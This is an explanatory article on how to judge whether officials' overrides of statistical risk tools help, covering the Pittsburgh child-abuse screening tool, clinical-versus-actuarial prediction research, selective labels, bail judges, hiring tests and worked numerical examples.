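# When human discretion improves on a statistical rule: evidence from public services and the review of automated decisions

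## What a rule can do, and what a person might add

Public bodies often can't deal with every person, report or premises, so they have to choose, for example, which families to visit, which unemployed people to train or which defendants to hold before trial. Many use a statistical rule, which is a fixed procedure that turns recorded facts about a case into a score, a ranking or a recommended decision. Most also let an official overrule it. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about whether experts predict better than formulas. More recently, economists and political scientists have begun to measure what happens when officials depart from a rule in real cases, and their findings conflict.

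A typical case, reported in *Can an Algorithm Tell When Kids Are in Danger?* (Hurley, 2018), began with a call to Pittsburgh's child abuse hotline on the Wednesday after Thanksgiving 2016. A preschool teacher said that a three-year-old had described a man bleeding and shaking on the floor of the child's home. The teacher had seen on the news that the mother's boyfriend had died there of an overdose. The call screener, Timothy Byrne, found allegations against the family going back to 2008, including drug use, domestic violence and medical neglect. The agency had substantiated none of them, and the new report fell short of the legal minimum for sending a caseworker. Byrne entered "Low risk" and "No safety threat" (also noted in NextDraft's *Soft(ware) Skills*). He then opened the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses county records to compute a risk score from 1 to 20. The family scored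 19, which put it in the top 5 percent for risk. Byrne was sceptical, but he and his supervisor opened an investigation.

The caseworker who visited found no beds and little furniture, though there was food in the refrigerator and the children said they had no worries. Two months later the mother's treatment centre told the caseworker that the mother had failed her three latest drug tests, and the agency obtained an emergency order and took the children away. Nobody knows how the children would have fared at home, so we can't conclude that the score was right and Byrne wrong. And if Byrne had kept to his first view, the agency would probably never have learned of the drug tests. This is an instance of selective labels, the problem that an outcome is visible only for cases decided one way.

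Byrne had what the literature calls discretion, the authority to decide differently from what the tool recommended. The county presented the score as "a second opinion on every incoming call" (Hurley's article, reproduced by FlowingData, 2018), so he could have closed the report despite the score. That would have been an override, a single decision that departs from the rule's recommendation. The override rate is the share of cases in which a decision-maker overrides the rule. Escalation means sending a case or an automated action to a person, or to a more senior person, before it takes effect or becomes final. For example, a screener escalates a doubtful call by referring it to a supervisor before closing it.

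### Experts against formulas

In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) date the earliest comparison of human and statistical prediction they could find to 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each of 3,000 men on parole in Illinois, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable and how many unfavourable. Three prison psychiatrists made their own forecasts. They did slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and markedly worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that used two variables, an aptitude test score and the student's high school record. The counsellors had both, plus a personality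 inventory, an eight-page form and an interview. They predicted female students' grades about as well as the equation did, and male students' grades less well.

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, collected about 20 such studies in his 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. The statistical method equalled or beat the expert in every one. Meehl had counted one study in the experts' favour, but its figures turned out to be inflated, and it should have counted as a tie. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed a much larger body of studies in 1989 and came to the same conclusion.

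Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) explained in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* that the dispute was only about how to combine facts, not where the facts came from. A formula can use a nurse's rating or an interviewer's impression. Grove and Meehl describe a 1941 study of a scale for predicting the results of electroshock therapy. Its inputs were 30 ratings, some quite vague, from social histories and psychiatric examinations. Among patients who went into remission, the scale was right 90% of the time, compared with 52% for the psychiatric staff.

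In the largest count, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled the 136 studies they could find on human health and behaviour, which contained 617 separate comparisons. Grove and Meehl's earlier summary of the same work counted a study for one side only if the gap was about as large as 60% of predictions right against 50%. By that standard, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were roughly level and 8 favoured the expert. In the full paper, the formula was about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), a later review of 67 studies restricted to mental health practitioners, also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate.

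The experts tied about as often as they lost, and the usual margin was modest. In the median study, formulas were right 73% of the time and clinicians 68%, according to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, quoted on the economics blog Conversable Economist. Grove and Meehl count the ties in favour of the formula because it generally costs less. They add that in most of the studies the expert had all the formula's data and more, and still did not win. Experience and years of training made little difference, and the eight exceptions had no field or profession in common.

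The 136 studies may understate the case for using a rule in a public agency, because the formula did not have more data than the expert in any of them. In Pittsburgh it clearly did. Hurley notes that Byrne would have needed hours to find in the county's databases what the program retrieved in seconds, and screeners have at most an hour for each call.

### Why simple formulas did well

Most of the successful formulas were linear. They multiply each fact by a fixed weight and add up the results:

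score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

where the x's are the facts and the w's the weights. Two people with the same facts always get the same score. An official who reads the same file on two different days may well reach two different views, and this unsystematic scatter is what writers on judgement call noise.

Noise lowers accuracy even when the official's general approach is sound. Suppose an official's judgement consists of a stable weighing of the facts plus random variation, and the stable part alone would correlate with the outcome at 0.50. If the standard deviation of the random part is three-quarters that of the stable part, the actual judgement correlates with the outcome at 0.50 ÷ √(1 + 0.75²), or 0.40. A formula that copied the official's usual weights would restore the correlation to 0.50 without any new information.

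The weights need not be very good. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), distinguished proper linear models, whose weights a statistician chooses to fit the outcome as closely as possible, from improper ones, whose weights come from intuition or are all equal. Both kinds tended to beat clinical intuition, because when every fact points in roughly the right direction, different sets of positive weights produce similar rankings. The weights still matter somewhat. Grove and Meehl found that fitted weights did best and plain sums did less well.

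A rule can predict better than a person and still predict poorly. Sunstein's example is the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 research teams used data on thousands of children, from birth to age nine, to predict how they and their families would be doing when the children were 15. The best methods did only slightly better than chance at predicting events such as a parent losing a job. A caseworker who knows the family might do better, but it is equally possible that such events are hard for anyone to foresee.

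### The broken leg

Meehl gave the standard example of a fact that should override a formula. Suppose an equation gives a professor a 90% probability of going to the cinema tonight, and someone then learns that he has just broken his leg. Nobody sensible would stick with the equation. Its designer left out broken legs because the data would contain hardly any, but anyone can verify that the professor has one, and it will almost certainly keep him from going.

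Most of the facts that lead officials to override a score, such as a caseworker's sense that a mother is evasive, are harder to verify than a fracture and much less closely related to the outcome. Dawes, Faust and Meehl argued in 1989 that experts who are free to make exceptions make so many that their mistaken corrections outnumber the good ones.

Practitioners often replied that they used both methods. Grove and Meehl call this a "compromise" that avoids the issue, since someone who has to act on two conflicting predictions must in the end follow one. That is true of any single case, but the same method need not prevail in every case. Suppose that in 100 yes-or-no cases the rule is right in 73 and the official, judging alone, in 68, which are Sunstein's median figures. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that both are right in 60 cases and both wrong in 19. Then only the rule is right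 in 13 cases, and only the official in 8. An official who overrides the rule in all 21 disagreements reduces the number of correct decisions to 68. One who overrides it in just those 8 cases raises the number to 81. This would be complementarity, in which a person and a rule together do better than either alone. If all errors are equally serious, overrides help on balance when more than half of them are right.

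The older studies were not designed to test whether officials can make that selection. Grove and his colleagues even excluded comparisons in which experts could reserve judgement on some cases while the formula had to predict for all. This was fair for comparing two methods, but an official who usually follows the rule and occasionally departs from it is in effect reserving judgement on most cases. Newer research examines officials who can see the score. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), for example, study a large American county whose computer system could display a risk score to child protection staff in morning sessions but not in the afternoon.

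### What an official may know, and may get wrong

The broken leg is an extreme case of private information, meaning facts relevant to the outcome that the official knows but the rule leaves out. Sunstein suggests that such information probably explains why, in one line of work on bail, the best tenth of judges outperform an algorithm that beats the rest. If caseworkers regularly notice something that matters, the agency can ask them to record it and add it to the formula, as the designers of the electroshock scale did with psychiatric impressions. Only information that is too rare or too awkward to put on a form then has to stay private.

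An official may also have a better grasp of the agency's goal, because a rule predicts a recorded outcome that only stands in for it. The Pittsburgh tool estimates the chance that the agency will later take the child into care, not the chance of serious injury, and a screener might reasonably consider the difference. But people can disagree about who understands the goal better. Erin Dalton, one of the officials in charge of the tool, told Hurley that what screeners call clinical decision-making is "someone's opinion", and complained that they looked at the immediate allegation and neglected the child's risk over the next year or two.

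A person might also catch bad data. Knowledge at Wharton's *How algorithms worsen inequality*, an interview with the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, discusses a system in Los Angeles for matching homeless people with housing. The system counted time in jail as time housed, so a spell in jail could lower a person's priority score. A caseworker who knew where the person had been sleeping could see that the entry was misleading without any special skill at prediction.

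Despite these advantages, judgement has faults, including noise and bias. Bias is error that leans consistently in one direction, for instance against families of a certain kind. The MetaFilter discussion thread *Can an algorithm tell when kids are in danger?* (2018) quotes Walter Smith Jr., a deputy director of the Pittsburgh agency, who said that a screener who grew up with an alcoholic parent might give more weight to a parent's drinking. This is a bias in that screener's own decisions, and it is also noise across an office whose screeners had different childhoods, because a family's treatment depends on who picks up the phone. A commenter in the thread objected that a formula might only make existing biases look objective. Dalton conceded part of this to Hurley, since the county's records show which families people report, not which families abuse their children. A rule removes the variation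 between screeners, but it can apply a bias in the records to every case.

People also give too much weight to vivid facts. They remember a teacher's description of a man bleeding on the floor better than eight years of unproven allegations in a database, regardless of which is the better guide. What an official learns face to face is often vivid, which is a reason not to trust private information too readily.

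### Need and benefit

Even a perfect prediction may not settle who should get a service. A person's need is how badly they would fare without the service, and their benefit is how much the service would change that. In the following example, whose figures are again invented, a support worker has time for only one of two tenants.

| | Chance of eviction without help | Chance of eviction with help | Benefit |
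| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| Ben | 50% | 15% | 35 points |

Anna's need is greater, and a rule that ranks tenants by their risk of eviction puts her first. But her debts are so large that the support worker can do little about them. The expected number of evictions is 0.85 + 0.50 = 1.35 if Anna gets the help and 0.90 + 0.15 = 1.05 if Ben gets it. An agency might still choose Anna because it thinks the worst off should come first, but it would be accepting more evictions.

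Risk scores usually measure something close to need, because past records show how people fared. Benefit is harder to estimate, since it requires knowing how the same person would have fared with and without the service. Rhema Vaithianathan, one of the two researchers behind the Pittsburgh tool, told Hurley that an agency's services might be fine and yet go to "the wrong families". She meant families at lower risk, so she was judging by need. A caseworker who helps Ben instead of Anna overrides such a score and prevents more evictions, provided the caseworker can tell whose outcome the help would change.

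Officials may not choose clients by how much they would benefit. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public in effect make policy, because their instructions are vague and they have more cases than they have time for. They cope by sorting people into types, making some of them wait, and favouring clients who are likely to count as successes, which he called creaming. A support worker who did this would see a third tenant with a 10% chance of eviction as an excellent choice, although the worker could lower her risk by at most 10 percentage points.

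## How to tell whether an override helped

The outcome of a single override is weak evidence of whether the override was right. A support worker who takes on tenants with a 10% chance of eviction will have a good record even if the support has no effect, because about nine in ten of them would keep their homes anyway. A judge may be right to release people who each have a 5% chance of offending, even though about one in twenty of them will offend. To find out whether overrides help, a researcher has to look at many of them together and estimate the rule-only outcome, meaning what would have happened if officials had followed the rule in every case. Some of the facts needed for that estimate don't exist.

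### Outcomes that nobody sees

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that wanted to know whether a statistical model could improve its decisions on very small loans. Loan officers had decided all the past applications, and the company had repayment records for the loans they approved. A researcher can run a model on every old application and compare its recommendation with the officer's decision.

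| Officer's decision | Model's recommendation | Would the applicant have repaid? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approve | Approve | Known |
| Approve | Refuse | Known |
| Refuse | Refuse | Unknown, but the decision is the same either way |
| Refuse | Approve | Unknown |

Repayment records can show whether a loan officer was right to approve an applicant the model would have refused, but not whether the officer was right to refuse one the model would have approved, because no loan was made. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this gap its name. In machine learning, a "label" is a recorded outcome.

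The results of people an official approved are an unreliable guide to how similar people she refused would have done, because some of her reasons for refusing them may not be in the file. Suppose that 100 defendants have the same low score. A judge releases 80 of them, of whom 8 offend, or 10%. She holds the other 20 because they made threats in the courtroom, and 10 of them would have offended if released. If she had released all 100, 18% would have offended. A researcher who assumed a rate of 10% for the whole group would make the rule look safer than it is, because the rate was that low only among the people the judge chose to release.

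Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, write this mistake as an extra term in the comparison between a judge and a rule:

apparent gap = true gap + (misconduct rate if everyone below the cutoff went free − misconduct rate among those below it who did go free)

In the example, the term in brackets is 18% − 10%, so the judge looks 8 percentage points worse than she is. If she had held 20 people who were less likely to offend than those she released, the term would be negative and make her look better than she is. It is zero only if her decisions are unrelated to who would offend.

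One could avoid guessing how detained defendants would have behaved by calculating the results for both extremes, assuming either that all of them would have behaved well or that all of them would have offended. Angelova and colleagues did this for 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city and found that the share who did worse than the rule could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

Bail and lending decisions are in one way easier to evaluate. A refused applicant can't default, and a detained defendant can't miss a court date by absconding, so the only outcome in doubt is what would happen if the person got the loan or was released. With job training or housing, an agency that cares about benefit needs to know how each person would fare both with and without the service. It can observe only one of these, so it has to estimate the other for everyone, including the people it served.

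### The same number of releases

Suppose 100 defendants come before a judge. She releases 70, and 13 of them offend before trial, a misconduct rate of 18.6%. The rule, at its usual cutoff, recommends releasing 80, of whom 16 (20%) would offend, so the judge seems to have done better.

But she also released fewer people, and the rule's misconduct rate would fall too if the agency lowered its cutoff. Of the 80 defendants the rule recommends for release, 4 of the riskiest ten would offend. Without those ten, the rule would release 70 people, and 12 of them (17.1%) would offend. At the judge's release rate, the rule therefore releases one fewer offender than she does.

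How many people to release and which people to release are separate questions. If the judge is simply more cautious than the designers of the rule, the agency can have the same caution by moving the cutoff, with no need for overrides. Angelova and colleagues therefore measure the effect of a judge's discretion as

Δⱼ = Mⱼ − M₍rule at j's rate₎

where Mⱼ is the share of judge j's released defendants who offend, and the second term is the share who would offend if the rule chose the same number of people. A judge who departs from the recommendations only because she prefers a different number keeps to the rule's ranking, and her Δ is zero. It is positive if her own ranking is worse than the rule's and negative if hers is better. In the example it is 18.6 − 17.1, or about 1.4 points before rounding.

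This leaves open whether 70 or 80 is the better number. Angelova and colleagues acknowledge that a judge working with the rule might also choose a different release rate, which would require another comparison. A housing programme with 70 flats doesn't have this problem, because the official and the rule have to fill the same number.

### What an official has to beat

The rule is the obvious benchmark, but it also helps to have a lower one, which is the result of making the same number of overrides in cases chosen at random. In the example, suppose that 25 of the 100 defendants would offend if all were released, 12 of them among the 70 with the lowest scores and 13 among the other 30. Suppose also that the judge releases 70 people, including 10 whom the rule would have held at the same release rate. She therefore also held 10 whom the rule would have released, which makes 20 overrides in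 total.

On average, drawing ten people at random from the 30 would add 4.3 offenders (10 × 13/30), and drawing ten from the 70 would remove 1.7 (10 × 12/70).

| How the 70 releases are chosen | Expected offenders | Misconduct rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By the rule | 12 | 17.1% |
| By the judge | 13 | 18.6% |
| By the rule, with 20 random overrides | 14.6 | 20.9% |
| By lot from all 100 | 17.5 | 25.0% |

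The judge's overrides had better results than overrides made at random, but the court would still have had fewer offenders if she had always followed the rule.

A judge can do this well knowing only the defendants' risk scores. Suppose that 12 of the rule's 70 people would offend, including 3 of the 10 riskiest, and that 4 of the next 10 on the list would. A judge who swapped those two groups of ten would have 12 − 3 + 4 = 13 offenders. An official who overrides only close calls will pass the lower test, because this does less harm than overriding at random.

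Beating the rule at the same rate is much stronger evidence. The official must then have used something outside the score, though not necessarily private information. Angelova and colleagues point out that many risk tools are deliberately simple, so a judge might do better by weighing the listed facts more sensibly. Researchers need a further test to tell whether the improvement came from private information or better weighing, but they don't need it to tell whether discretion helped.

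An official whose overrides do worse than random ones is picking the wrong cases. Angelova and colleagues describe most judges' overrides as no better than random, but they compare the judges with the lottery in the bottom row, which covers all defendants. That lottery is ordinarily easier to beat than random departures from a useful rule, so failing to beat it is a worse result than failing to beat random overrides.

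### Running the rule on old cases

The easiest way to estimate what would have happened under the rule alone is to simulate it. As D'Amour notes, a researcher can apply a rule to any past case and knows exactly which facts went into it. Researchers can't reproduce a loan officer's judgment in the same way, since the officer may have relied on an unrecorded impression. The simulation shows what the rule would have decided in every case, but researchers can observe the consequences of that decision only where the official made the same choice.

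Statisticians have standard corrections for unrepresentative samples, such as giving more weight to approved applicants who resemble the refused ones. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue that these corrections often fail here, even if officials use no information beyond the file. If loan officers refuse every applicant of a certain kind, there are no approved applicants of that kind to give more weight to.

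Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a way around this, called contraction, which relies on some officials being more lenient than others. Suppose judge A releases 90 of every 100 defendants and judge B releases 70, and both see the same mix of people. The researcher takes A's 90, whose outcomes are all on record, and removes the 20 with the highest scores. The outcomes of the remaining 70 show what the rule achieves at B's release rate, so the researcher doesn't have to guess what detained defendants would have done.

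Judge A helped select the 70 by first removing ten people, possibly because of things the rule couldn't detect. The method credits the rule with any benefit from those removals. It also can't test the rule at release rates above 90%. Both problems shrink as the most lenient official gets closer to approving everyone.

Any simulation also assumes that outcomes stay the same when the agency adopts the rule, which is reasonable for a small change. But if a rule sends twice as many people on a training course, the course may get worse, and the agency could not see this in its old records.

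### Extrapolating to an official who releases everyone

Angelova and colleagues go further than contraction. They need to know what the misconduct rate would be if everyone with a score at or below some cutoff were released. If one judge had released all those people, and her cases were typical, they could use the misconduct rate among her cases. Usually there is no such judge for every cutoff, so they use other judges' results to estimate what hers would have been.

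This depends on as-if random assignment, meaning that which official gets a case is unrelated to the case's features. About 60 judges staffed the court over the years of the study, working rotating shifts around the clock, and whoever was on duty took the case. The researchers found no sign that particular judges got particular kinds of people among defendants arrested at the same time and place. The judges therefore faced the same underlying risk, and differences in their results reflect their decisions and chance.

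The procedure for one cutoff s is as follows. For each judge k, take only the defendants with scores at or below s, and calculate the share she released, Rₖ(s), and the share of those released who offended, Mₖ(s). Then fit a straight line through the judges:

Mₖ(s) = α + βRₖ(s)

and read it off at a release rate of 100%:

estimated rule-only misconduct rate at s = α + β

Suppose that judges who release 80% of this group have a misconduct rate of 13%, and judges who release 90% have a rate of 14%. The misconduct rate rises by one percentage point for every ten-point increase in the release rate, so extending the line to full release gives 15%. If the group makes up three-quarters of all defendants, 15% is the rate to compare with that of a judge who releases three-quarters of everyone she sees.

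The actual data covered 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020. The line for all defendants reached 14.7%, with a standard error of 1.0 point. For defendants the rule recommended for release, just over 80% of the total, it reached 13.8%. The researchers repeated this for cutoffs that gave release rates from just under 70% to 100%, and joined the results to give every judge a benchmark at her own release rate.

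The straight line is an assumption. A more flexible fit, which gave more weight to judges who released nearly everyone, lowered the two estimates to 13.5% and 12.8%, making the judges look slightly worse. In another check, the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants. The estimated share of judges who did worse than the rule was then at least 87%, compared with 90% originally. The check worked because, at the lower scores, there was generally at least one judge who released everyone. In a programme that accepts one applicant in ten, the line would have to run from about 10% to 100%, and its end point would be mostly guesswork.

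Economists who compare officials in this way often assume that a lenient judge releases everyone a strict judge would, plus some others. This in effect assumes that all judges are equally good at spotting risk. Angelova and colleagues don't need this assumption, but they do have to adjust for differences between shifts, and the adjustment assumes that a judge who is relatively lenient by day is also relatively lenient by night.

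Chance can easily make an average judge look very good or very bad. If a judge releases 83 people with a true misconduct rate of 15%, the observed rate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Angelova and colleagues correct for this when estimating what share of judges do better than the rule, but they say most of the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to grade a particular judge.

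The method also requires everyone to agree on the goal. In this court, the law required judges to consider only the risk of missed hearings and new crimes. A judge passing sentence may legitimately consider other factors, and a score that ignored them would wrongly make her look inaccurate.

### Officials who override more often

Another design compares officials who often override a rule with those who rarely do, which avoids estimating what would have happened under the rule alone. If officials override the rule only when they know something it leaves out, those who do so more often should get better results. If their results are worse, some of the overrides are probably due to bias or error.

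In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) used this idea to study 15 private firms filling low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work. An online test of skills and personality rated 48% of applicants green, 32% yellow and 20% red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whoever they preferred. The main outcome was how long new workers stayed, which mattered because the firms paid for several weeks of training and the median worker left after 99 days.

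The test itself was useful. As firms introduced it at different sites on different dates, Hoffman and colleagues could compare workers hired with and without it, and found that it lengthened stays by about 25%. They then counted how often each of 445 managers went against it. Hiring a yellow applicant counts as one exception for every green applicant left unhired, and hiring a red one counts as one for every unhired green or yellow:

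exception rate = (yellows hired × greens not hired + reds hired × greens and yellows not hired) ÷ the largest number of exceptions possible

The denominator adjusts for some managers having more chances to make exceptions. Suppose there are 5 green and 5 yellow applicants for 4 jobs, and the manager hires 3 greens and 1 yellow. The yellow was hired ahead of 2 greens, which counts as 2 exceptions. If the manager had hired 4 yellows and no greens, each yellow would have been hired ahead of 5 greens, for a maximum of 20 exceptions. The exception rate is therefore 2 out of 20, or 10%.

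The average exception rate in the data was 22%. Among managers at the same site with similar applicants, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher (about 10 percentage points) hired people whose time in the job was 6% to 7% shorter. Sites where managers made more exceptions also gained less from the test.

Hoffman and colleagues looked at whether managers were giving up some length of stay to get more productive workers. They had output per hour for about a quarter of the hires, and found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired appreciably more productive workers.

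Selective labels are a problem here too, because nobody knows how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. But some applicants whom a manager passed over got a job at the same site in a later month. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer than the yellow, though this estimate is imprecise. Compared with reds chosen ahead of them, passed-over greens stayed 14% longer and passed-over yellows 12% longer. These late hires aren't a random sample of rejected applicants, but the comparison concerns actual exceptions rather than managers' general reputations.

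The data did not include job offers. If every green applicant turned the job down, a manager who then hired a yellow one would wrongly appear to have overridden the test. The result held when Hoffman and colleagues kept only the pools with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where this mistake is less likely. Nobody assigned managers to applicants at random, so some managers may also regularly face applicants who are weaker in ways the colour ratings don't capture.

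Even if managers who override the test more often reliably do worse, following it in every case may not be best. A manager who overrides 5% of the time might do better than the test alone, while one who overrides 30% of the time does worse than both. The pattern may also not hold elsewhere. In the bail court, Angelova and colleagues found no significant relation between how often judges overrode the rule and how well they did. An agency can use override rates to decide whose decisions to review more closely, but they are a poor measure of skill.

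### Randomising who sees the score

Where the law requires a person to make the decision, researchers can still randomise whether that person sees the score. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) did this in Dane County, Wisconsin, for *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* At a defendant's first hearing there, a judge either requires cash bail or accepts a signature bond, which requires no deposit. In a random subset of cases, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a risk tool based on age and criminal history, with a recommendation. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases where the judge had not seen it and in about 24% of cases where the judge had.

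Such a trial can show whether the score reduced the judge's errors, even though nobody sees what the people given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Let F be the share of all defendants whom the judge releases and who offend, B the share given bail, and P the share who would offend if released. The would-be offenders who got bail make up P − F, so the share given bail needlessly is B − (P − F). Adding the two kinds of error gives

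total errors = F + B − (P − F) = 2F + B − P

P is unknown, but random assignment makes it the same on average in both groups, so it cancels when we subtract one group's errors from the other's. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Without the score, the judge sets bail for 300 and releases the other 700 without it, of whom 100 offend. With the score, the judge sets bail for 280 and releases 720, of whom 105 offend. The change in errors is 2 × 5 − 20 = −10, so the score prevented ten errors. This assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. The assumption would fail if, for example, hearing the judge read out the score frightened a defendant into behaving.

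The trial compares the same person's decisions with and without a score, so it cannot show whether the person does better than the rule. Suppose a judge ignores the score and is right in 70 of 100 cases either way. The trial finds no effect, whether the rule alone would have been right in 60 cases or in 80. Or suppose seeing the score raises the judge from 70 to 75, while the rule alone would have reached 80. The trial then finds that the score helped, even though the judge's overrides led to five fewer correct decisions than the rule alone. The child protection experiment that showed scores in the morning and hid them in the afternoon has the same limitation.

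Evaluating the rule alone requires returning to the simulation and its missing outcomes. In Dane County, the judge decided 943 cases without a score and required bail in 89 where the tool recommended a signature bond. If a person in one of those 89 cases would have offended on a signature bond, the judge was right and the tool was wrong. Otherwise, the tool was right and the judge was wrong. Each case can therefore change the difference between their error counts by two, so the difference between their error rates is uncertain by about 19 percentage points (2 × 89/943). Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow this range by combining cases decided with and without a score, and for some outcomes they conclude that the tool alone would do worse than the judge. Where the law allows, a third group of cases decided by the rule alone would give a more direct comparison.

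An official's response to a score may also change with practice. People may come to trust a tool too much, grow tired of its alerts, or learn when to rely on it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials dealt with such changes. They define four effects, which the invented accuracy rates below illustrate.

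| Official's experience of the score | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- |
| Has never had it | 70% |
| Has it for the first time today | 76% |
| Has always had it | 73% |
| Has always had it until today | 66% |

The immediate effect is 76 − 70, or 6 points. The habituation effect, the change due to long use, is 73 − 76, or −3 points. These add up to the global effect of 3 points, the difference between always having the score and never having it. The skilling effect is 66 − 70, or −4 points, because these officials have become worse at deciding alone.

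A trial that hides the score in some of an experienced official's cases would compare about 73 with 66 and show a gain of 7 points, more than twice the global effect. In the Dane County trial, the same judge handled cases with and without the score. An earlier analysis of that trial found no carry-over between the two, but the test may have been too weak to detect it.

Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly assigning officials to groups, so that some always have the score, some never do, some get it at staggered dates and some lose it at staggered dates. This design can estimate all four effects, but it spreads a limited number of officials over more groups, so its estimate of the global effect is less precise than one from simply comparing officials who always have the score with those who never do. The effect of overrides measured in the first month may not last. In the hiring study, the gains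 from the test appeared to grow over time, perhaps because managers were learning to use it.

### How often an override has to be right

Suppose that a researcher has managed to estimate how many overrides were right. Call this share q. Each right override corrects an error and is worth G. Each of the rest spoils a decision that the rule had got right, at a cost of L. The average gain per override is then

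qG − (1 − q)L

and overriding helps when qG exceeds (1 − q)L. Rearranging, q has to exceed L ÷ (G + L). If the two kinds of error are equally serious, this gives the earlier threshold of one half. Otherwise the break-even point depends on which way the official departs from the rule.

In an invented example, a child protection hotline's visit to a family in danger prevents harm worth £9,000 after the cost of the visit, and a needless visit costs £1,000 in staff time and distress. When a screener orders a visit despite the rule's recommendation against one, G is £9,000 and L is £1,000, so the screener needs to be right more than 10% of the time. When the screener closes a case despite a recommendation to visit, G is £1,000 and L is £9,000, so the screener needs to be right more than 90% of the time.

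| Kind of override | Number | Right | Gain from right ones | Loss from wrong ones | Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visit against the rule | 100 | 20 | £180,000 | £80,000 | +£100,000 |
| Close against the rule | 50 | 40 | £40,000 | £90,000 | −£50,000 |

The screeners are right in 80% of the cases they close and 20% of those they add, but the added visits are the ones that help. Letting screeners add visits but not cancel them would double the net gain. An agency that judged screeners by accuracy alone might instead let them cancel visits but not add them.

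The money values may be the hardest part to set, because different people bear the losses. D'Amour points out that a bad loan hurts the lender, whereas a wrongful refusal hurts the applicant and never appears in the lender's accounts. A lender that counts only its own losses will set the break-even point in the wrong place.

Researchers can also measure q more easily for some overrides than for others. When a judge releases someone against the rule, the court later learns whether that person offended, but when she detains someone against it, nobody learns whether that person would have offended. In the bail court that Angelova and colleagues studied, roughly half of all overrides were detentions, so a direct count of good and bad overrides would leave out that half.

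Finding the cases to override also takes time. If the screeners read 3,000 files to make the 100 useful overrides, the £100,000 comes to about £33 a file. If reading a file costs more than that, the agency would do better to follow the rule, or to have screeners read only the files where an override is most likely to be right.

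## Bail judges and parole officers

Bail judges have little time to look for cases where they should override a statistical rule. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, hearings generally last less than five minutes. The defendant appears by video from the jail, and the prosecutor is almost never there. The judge has usually read a short report from the pretrial services agency beforehand and decided whether to release the defendant outright, attach conditions such as drug treatment or regular check-ins, require money bail, or order detention. Angelova and colleagues group these options into release and detention, and count people who don't pay their bail as detained.

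A judge can err by releasing someone who then misses a court date or commits a new crime, which the researchers measure by arrests. A judge can also err by detaining someone who would have done neither.

The city was one of the first in the United States to give its judges risk scores. The formula adds up points for facts such as the defendant's age, earlier arrests and convictions, pending charges, and whether the person is already on probation or parole. It converts the totals into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. About 16% of defendants score 6 for new arrest, which leads to a recommendation to detain them. The recommendation for everyone else is release, usually with check-ins by phone or in person. The report that judges receive also includes facts the formula does not use, such as the details of the charge, the defendant's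 address, and any concerns of the pretrial officer, such as a threat to a victim.

These scores are useful but far from exact. A common measure of their accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen person who offends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. A coin toss would get 0.5, and a score that always ranked them correctly would get 1. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reports that a systematic review of six pretrial tools found values between 0.64 and 0.73. Those values leave plenty of room for a judge who knows something relevant about the defendant to improve on the score.

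### Most judges did worse than the rule

The judges detained 12% of the defendants whom the rule recommended for release, and released 54% of those it recommended for detention. Overall, they overrode the rule in 18% of cases. The recommendation still affected their decisions, since release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where it changed from release to detention.

With each judge's release rate held fixed, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points (standard error 0.5), or about 15% of the average rate. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the rule (standard error 6.1 points) and that 69% did worse than a lottery that released the same number of defendants at random. The lottery estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14.1 points, so the true share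 could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all judges. They kept both conclusions in the version they published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

By the researchers' main estimate, the judges did worse than a lottery would have at choosing whom to release. They released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released missed court or were arrested. The estimate is that this rate would have been 14.7% if everyone had been released, which implies a rate of only about 9% among the detained defendants. The estimate has a standard error of one point, and if it were one point higher, the detained group would have been about as risky as the released group. If the judges had been good at identifying dangerous defendants, the detained group should have been much riskier than the released group.

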